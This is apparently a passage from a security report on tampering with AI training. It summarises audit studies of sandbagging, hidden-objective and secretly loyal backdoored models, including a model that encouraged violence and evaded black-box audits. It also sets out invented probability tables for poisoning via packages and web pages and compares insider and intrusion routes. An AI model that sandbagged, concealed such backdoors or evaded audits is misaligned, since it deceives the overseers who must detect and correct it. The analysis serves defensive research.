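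That is encouraging, because a lab has full access to its own models. But the teams knew they were in an exercise and that the model probably had something hidden in it. The researchers had also built the objective into behaviour the model showed fairly often, whereas a narrow trigger might never come up.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder contest, in which the auditors also had to avoid false alarms. A red team prepared five models. Two deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one model correctly and wrongly accused all three honest ones. In a further 80 hours, when they could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

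Training on one correct example of a test answer did restore the full performance of every model that was underperforming on that test. A lab can therefore remove some hidden behaviour without finding it, as long as it knows which task to train on. It doesn't know that when a backdoor's trigger is unknown. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team of auditors and ten models, counting a practice round, are too few for reliable statistics.

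Labs increasingly use AI agents as auditors because agents can repeat the work cheaply. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave 56 models one hidden behaviour each, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then made ten guesses about each model's hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations, or 58.0% with the best tool, which had the audited model continue many different pieces of plain text.

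The agent did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, where the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. It did worst on models that had learned from example conversations and had the tougher training against confession, with an average of 22.2% across all the tools. This helps defenders, because documents are the kind of training data a stranger can plant on the web. But each of these models was briefly fine-tuned on 40,000 such documents, which probably leaves clearer traces than a few hundred pages among trillions of tokens.

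In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned three Qwen models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to favour one politician, which is closer to what an attacker might want. When a user with extreme views proposed something violent that would benefit that politician, the models encouraged it about 70% of the time. They almost never did so in other conversations, and their ordinary replies barely changed.

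The auditors could only talk to the models or have them continue text. Across five standard techniques, they never detected the loyalty unless they already knew which politician it favoured. Knowing what kind of conversation triggered it didn't help. Even when they knew the politician's name, the best result was 17%, for one technique on one model. Reading the training data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated random samples for concern and picked out poisoned examples even when they made up only 3.125% of the data, though it raised more false alarms as the share fell. If only one document in many millions were poisoned, a random sample would contain no poisoned documents.

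Lamerton and Roger's experiment also shows that a more flexible backdoor takes more training. A model learned to give a fixed response to a fixed trigger almost perfectly from fewer than 1,000 examples. The loyalty took far longer to learn, and the diluted versions were trained on poisoned examples about 48,000 times. An outsider would have trouble getting that many into a lab's fine-tuning data.

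Anthropic has stress-tested its own audits four times on deliberately misaligned models. The audits worked in the first three exercises, but researchers had worked hard to disguise the model in only one of those. In the latest exercise, the model put bugs into code only after several sessions with the same memory file, and the audit missed this behaviour. Anthropic's monitoring of everyday use caught it, and its reinforcement-learning monitors flagged the data that had taught the model to do this.

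The company explains that a model with a narrow fault may behave well on nearly every input, so an audit has little to find. A narrow fault also does less harm, because its trigger has to turn up in real use. But an attacker can arrange that by putting the trigger on a web page that an AI agent will read.

### One attempt in invented numbers

Suppose a capable attacker publishes a malicious version of a small package, hoping to plant a narrow trigger in one lab's next model. Every number below is invented. Each chance assumes that the attacker has already met the conditions above it, so the chances can be multiplied.

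| Condition | Chance, given the earlier ones | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | 50% | 50% |
| Upstream compromise | 30% | 15% |
| Admission | 20% | 3% |
| Reach | 50% | 1.5% |
| Effect | 20% | 0.3% |
| Survival | 50% | 0.15% |
| Concealment | 30% | 0.045% |

With these guesses, the attempt succeeds about once in 2,200 tries. Doubling all seven chances raises the success rate to 5.8%, and halving them lowers it to 0.00035%, a more than 16,000-fold difference. The example shows how the conditions interact, but it is not an estimate of the real risk.

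An attacker can try again with another package. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries would be 1 − (1 − 0.00045)ⁿ. They wouldn't be independent, because the attacker would probably use the same method each time. Suppose there is a 10% chance (20% × 50%) that the method takes effect in this lab's program and survives its later training, and that otherwise it fails every time. Repetition then helps only with the other five conditions, which together have a 0.45% chance per attempt:

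| Attempts | If every attempt is independent | If the method always works or always fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045% | 0.045% |
| 20 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 36% | 9.9% |

With a shared method, the total cannot exceed 10%, however many packages the attacker compromises. A thousand attempts is also unrealistic, because each one risks exposing the rest.

Correlation between admitting a bad version and failing to notice it can also help the attacker. Suppose half of labs are careful, admit the bad version 2% of the time, and fail to notice it 5% of the time once it is in. The other half are careless, with chances of 38% and 55%. The averages are 20% and 30%, as in the table of conditions. But 95% of the labs that admit the bad version are careless, so the chance that it goes unnoticed once admitted is 52.5%, not 30%. Using 52.5% raises the estimate for one attempt from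 0.045% to 0.079%.

### Poisoners, criminals and states

An untargeted poisoner, such as a website owner who resents AI companies, meets the early conditions with little effort and can affect every lab that crawls the page, but lacks a useful effect. Poison Fountain's pages, for example, contain assorted errors with no common trigger. A more organised group could agree on a trigger phrase and publish a few hundred pages containing it. They could then test the phrase on each new public model and add more pages if nothing happened. On the evidence so far, they might get gibberish or a biased opinion about a brand, but probably not an agent that reliably attacks its users.

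A criminal group like TeamPCP can already get malicious packages onto AI companies' machines. A backdoor that made coding agents run a command would be worth money to such a group, because it would give them access to customers' computers. But to stay unnoticed, the group would have to wait months for the model's release without stealing any credentials. TeamPCP has instead stolen credentials in attacks that outsiders soon noticed. Criminals who need quick income are more likely to fail at concealment than at any other condition.

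A state could spend two years winning a maintainer's trust, hire people who have trained large models, and rehearse on public frameworks. It could also steal a list of the packages in a lab's training image. In the invented example, raising dependence to 100% and reach to 90% makes a single attempt 3.6 times as likely to succeed, bringing its chance of success to 0.16%.

Such a list wouldn't tell the state how the lab's private program uses those packages, so the main obstacle would still be making the change have the intended effect. Bad luck with timing or with one maintainer matters less to an attacker who can keep trying, but a method that doesn't work in the lab's program will fail every time. The state would also learn little from a failure, because the lab's training logs are private. A state that only wants a narrow trigger may do better to plant web pages, as other attackers would,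 unless it also steals the training code.

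## Outside components compared with intrusion and insiders

How much labs should worry about attacks through outside components depends partly on how those attacks compare with intrusions and insiders. A state that has broken into a lab to steal its training code may no longer need a malicious package, because it might be able to change the code directly. An employee wouldn't have to break in to do the same.

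### Where the three routes overlap

With an outside component, the lab itself brings in the harmful material as part of a package, dataset or model. In an intrusion, someone gets into the lab's accounts, network or buildings without permission. An insider misuses access that the lab has granted.

A malicious package can also start an intrusion. At Grafana Labs, the attack began with a TanStack package and ended with a thief using a stolen credential. Replacing stolen credentials in time can stop such an intruder, but not a malicious library already inside a training image.

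Contractors are harder to classify because they usually have only partial access. A data supplier like Mercor may be able to change the examples it delivers but not the lab's code. A worker there who deliberately poisons a file is much like an insider, while a hacker who breaks in and changes the same file is committing an intrusion, though at the supplier rather than the lab. The lab receives the same file either way, so it should check contractors' data as carefully as anything else from outside.

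An AI agent that writes and runs code inside a lab may have as much access as an employee. *Threat Model*, part of a 2026 security standard for AI developers, treats misaligned or compromised AI models as a distinct form of insider threat. But an outsider can also exploit an agent's access without recruiting anyone, for example by planting instructions on a web page that the agent reads and follows.

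### The 38 attack methods in RAND's report

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, examines how someone could steal a frontier model. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 methods of attack, which they call vectors. They included a method if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts said it had happened in secret.

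RAND sorts the methods into nine categories. It doesn't use the three routes, so the last column here is an interpretation.

| RAND's category | Methods | Example | Closest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about | Intrusion |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking someone into revealing a password | Intrusion |
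| Undermining access control | 4 | Using a deliberate weakness in its encryption | Intrusion |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights | Intrusion |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Compromising machine-learning software | Mixed |
| Unexpected access to data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that a computer leaks | Intrusion |
| Physical access | 7 | Leaving an infected USB stick for staff to find | Intrusion |
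| Supply chain | 3 | Adding malicious code to a library | Mostly outside components |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee | Insider |

Only two of RAND's 38 attack methods closely match the attacks on open-source components. One is malicious third-party code in the lab's own codebase. The other is deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain, for which RAND gives torchtriton as an example. The remaining supply-chain methods involve equipment and services that a lab uses, and vendors that hold its information. The number of methods of each type is poor evidence of how likely that type of attack is, since RAND treats bribery as one method but lists seven kinds of physical access.

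The experts also scored how feasible each method was against an average technology company with basic security. They mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers about supply-chain attacks and human intelligence varied widely, and most said the AI-specific methods were very uncertain. Even so, they generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk and that labs should put a lot of effort into reducing it. RAND's report is therefore good evidence that labs should take insiders seriously, but it doesn't establish that insiders matter more than compromised packages.

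### Five levels of attacker and security

RAND divides attackers into five classes by the resources behind an operation and gives each class a matching security level (SL). Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures for outside software | Measures for insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | Check a program's reputation before using it | Basic security training |
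| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Review suppliers' security | None aimed at malicious staff |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Keep an inventory of software and hold suppliers to the lab's own standard | An insider-threat programme and approval by several people for sensitive actions |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Require SLSA Level 3 for all software | Occasional tests of employees' integrity |
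| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Use only software made in-house or by an extremely reliable source | Supervise everyone with physical access to the stored weights |

RAND puts insiders in the same class as criminal syndicates because defending against each costs about the same, though the measures only partly overlap. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

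The SL4 software rule would have rejected the malicious TanStack packages, but not a backdoor from a maintainer like Jia Tan. The SL5 rule might stop such a backdoor, but it would be extremely disruptive because a lab would have to rewrite most of its transitive dependencies or find a reason to trust each one. In 2024, RAND said that reaching SL5 was not yet possible.

### Theft and tampering need different defences

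RAND's report covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. It leaves out data poisoning because a thief would rarely need it, and it includes changes to a model's behaviour only as a step towards stealing weights. A lab could therefore reach one of RAND's security levels without knowing how well it had protected its training runs from tampering.

It is probably easier to limit access to finished weights than to everything that shapes them. Some of RAND's experts thought a lab should let only a few dozen people at most access the weights, while others thought so few was unnecessary or unworkable. Far more people need to change training code and data. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it in a given year (an invented number). The chance that at least one of n people does so is:

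1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

This is about 0.5% for 50 people and about 9.5% for 1,000. A lab that restricts access to its weights but lets 1,000 people change its training code has addressed only the smaller of these two risks.

Timing also matters more for tampering than for theft. A thief can take the weights at any time after training while the lab keeps a copy. Someone tampering with the model has to act before or during the training run, or replace the weights afterwards without anyone noticing.

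Newer work covers more of this problem. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, begin to turn RAND's highest security level into specific requirements. The standard's *Threat Model* lists integrity as a goal and mentions inputs an attacker could use to poison or backdoor a model. Its *Security Architecture* explains that the rules for buildings depend on whether a lab wants to prevent only theft or also sabotage.

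A task force whose participants include decision-makers at AI labs produced the standard. One of its leaders, Thiergart (2025), said in *Security* that the aim was to give American labs the option of SL5 within three years. The standard's online edition has 43 controls and a target of 2028 or 2029. This first version concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff, because labs have to plan those years ahead. Those priorities make sense given the deadline, but secure buildings alone will not stop a malicious package or a poisoned web page.

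RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, looks at the theft of ideas about how to build models. It lists 44 attack vectors and explains that some insights can leak in a brief conversation or through a glimpse of a screen. Such leaks also matter for tampering, because an outside attacker's biggest handicap is not knowing how the lab's training program works.

### The ByteDance intern

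The best-known accusation of insider sabotage of model training comes from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The company says that an intern, Tian Keyu, wrote and modified code to attack his own team's training tasks in June and July 2024. According to an internal notice described by Marketing-Interactive, he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources, and the attack used up computing resources. ByteDance dismissed him that August.

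The amount of damage is disputed. Rumours spread on Chinese social media in October that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called them exaggerated, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*. In a statement that Futurism quotes, the company said the former intern had interfered with a research project of its commercial technology team, but had not affected its large models or any commercial product. But Insurance Journal (2024) described the later lawsuit as one over an attack on the infrastructure for training large language models.

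ByteDance sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company also wanted a public apology and 20,000 yuan in expenses. The claim is far smaller than the rumoured losses, but this supports ByteDance's account only weakly, because a company has little reason to sue a student for tens of millions of dollars that he could never pay. ByteDance also had a commercial reason to play down the damage.

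If ByteDance's account is right, an intern with ordinary access disrupted training for weeks before he lost that access. Nobody has shown that a malicious package did this at a frontier lab. But wasting computing resources is much easier than planting a backdoor, and ByteDance hasn't said that any model acquired hidden behaviour. The case is decent evidence that an insider can interfere with training, but weak evidence about how precisely one could change a model.

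### The Google engineer

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, is a clearer example of theft. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that, according to prosecutors, he copied confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer for training models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports more than 500 files, but a later indictment alleged more than 1,000.

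Ding founded a company in China while he still worked at Google. He circulated a document there saying the company only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Prosecutors also said he had an intern use his Google badge so he would seem to be at the office while he was in China.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. He ruled that the evidence wasn't enough to prove that Ding knew or intended, while copying the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months less a day in prison for the trade-secret thefts.

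The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). On 19 October the State Department sanctioned his company and four others.

Nobody accused Ding of changing a model, and the descriptions of what he took don't include weights. But files like these could help someone else tamper with a model, because an attacker who knew how a lab coordinates its chips would have a better chance of writing a malicious library that worked there. An insider could therefore give an outside attacker the knowledge they lack without touching the training run.

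### Operation Aurora

Google also suffered one of the best-documented intrusions at a company that now trains frontier models. RAND reports that attackers stole trade secrets from Google and other leading American companies in a campaign called Operation Aurora. The campaign began with phishing, in which attackers send messages that trick people into opening a malicious link or file. Google disclosed the attack in January 2010.

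Besides theft, the intrusion created a risk of tampering. RAND cites a 2010 *Wired* article by Kim Zetter headlined "'Google' Hackers Had Ability to Alter Source Code". That ability isn't evidence that they changed any code. But intruders who can edit a company's code don't need to wait for the company to install a compromised component.

Google has rebuilt much of its security since Aurora. It also wasn't training large language models in 2010, so the attack doesn't show how hard it would be to get from an employee's computer to a training cluster.

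*The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. The hacker took details about the company's technology from a staff forum but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

### How the routes compare

Attackers would choose between these routes based on their goals. The judgements in this table are rough, and the reasons for them matter more than the labels.

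| | Outside component | Intrusion | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low for web pages or a stolen publishing account; high for years spent becoming a maintainer | Low with a stolen password; high against a well-defended cluster | Low if an employee acts alone; high if someone has to recruit or place one |
| Labs reached | Potentially many, because they share packages and web data | Usually one, or several through a shared supplier | Usually one |
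| Knowledge of the target | Little, because the lab's code is private | Grows as the intruder reads internal files | High from the start |
| Precision | Low, because the attacker can't test the change in the lab's program | High if the intruder reaches training code | Highest, because the insider can test the change and correct mistakes |
| Speed | A package can spread in minutes, but a lab may take months to use it in training | Often slow, because the first account rarely opens the cluster | Fast for someone who already has access; slow if a state has to place them |
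| Risk of exposure | High for packages, which anyone can inspect; lower for web pages | Moderate, because logins and network traffic leave records | Moderate, because ordinary work provides cover but logs may name the person |
| Fitness for theft | Good for passwords; poor for weights on an isolated cluster | Good | Good, especially for ideas that a person can remember |
| Fitness for tampering | Plausible for narrow triggers in web text; unproven for packages | Good with access to training code or data | Best, because the insider can choose the stage and see the results |

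An intrusion can reach many companies at once. In 2022 the criminal group Lapsus$ got access to 366 companies through Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, after compromising a vendor with access to Okta's systems. If several labs shared a supplier like Okta, an intruder could reach all of them, but would still have to break into each lab's training systems separately.

Cost also depends on what the attacker already has. RAND points out that a state can use the same hacking tools in many operations, so each extra attack costs much less than the first. The state can also use agents it trained long before it chose a target.

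### Which route deserves priority

People who rank insiders and intrusion above open-source components as threats argue that altering a model takes knowledge and good timing. An insider who can edit the training code has little need to find a component the lab depends on, compromise it upstream and get the lab to adopt the altered version. The insider can also see when the last stages of training begin, which makes it easier to plant something that will survive, and may know what the lab's audits look for. An intruder can learn some of this by reading internal messages.

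Those who rank upstream attacks above intrusion and insiders argue that an attacker can compromise one package and reach every lab that installs it, without having to recruit an employee who might refuse a bribe and report it. Both states and criminals use this route. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, reports that Amazon has linked a North Korean group to a surge in attacks on open-source software.

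Recruiting an employee may be easier than it sounds. RAND points out that the recruiter can pose as someone else and choose a story that suits the employee's beliefs, such as a wish for more openness or slower AI progress. Some people may help without realising they are doing anything wrong.

An invented example shows how much depends on recruitment. Suppose an insider who agrees to help has a 60% chance of making the change work, a 70% chance that it survives later training, and a 30% chance of staying hidden:

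0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 12.6%

If an attempt to recruit such a person succeeds 5% of the time, each attempt corrupts an average of 0.0063 models. Suppose a malicious package has a 0.045% chance of success at each of five labs, the invented figure used earlier for one lab. It corrupts an average of 0.00225 models, a little over a third as many. If recruitment succeeds less than about 1.8% of the time, the package corrupts more models on average. An attacker who cares about only one lab gains nothing from the package's chance of success at the other four.

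The public record doesn't settle this either. Malicious packages appear in it often partly because registries are open and security companies constantly scan them, whereas a lab's login records and personnel files are private. Many national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Package attacks therefore probably make up a smaller share of all attacks than of known ones.

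Insiders and intruders look more dangerous than outside components to a lab that fears the theft of its weights or a precise change to a model. Outside components matter more to someone who wants to protect many labs at once or who worries about crude triggers planted in web text. AI could change this. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also led the RAND study, expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources increasingly capable. A criminal group with a good coding model might overcome some of the ignorance that now makes malicious packages a poor tool for tampering.

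A lab can act before settling the argument, because some defences work against more than one route. For example, requiring a second person to approve any change to the training image, including the versions of its packages, would hinder a lone insider, an intruder with one stolen account and a malicious package that arrives in an update.
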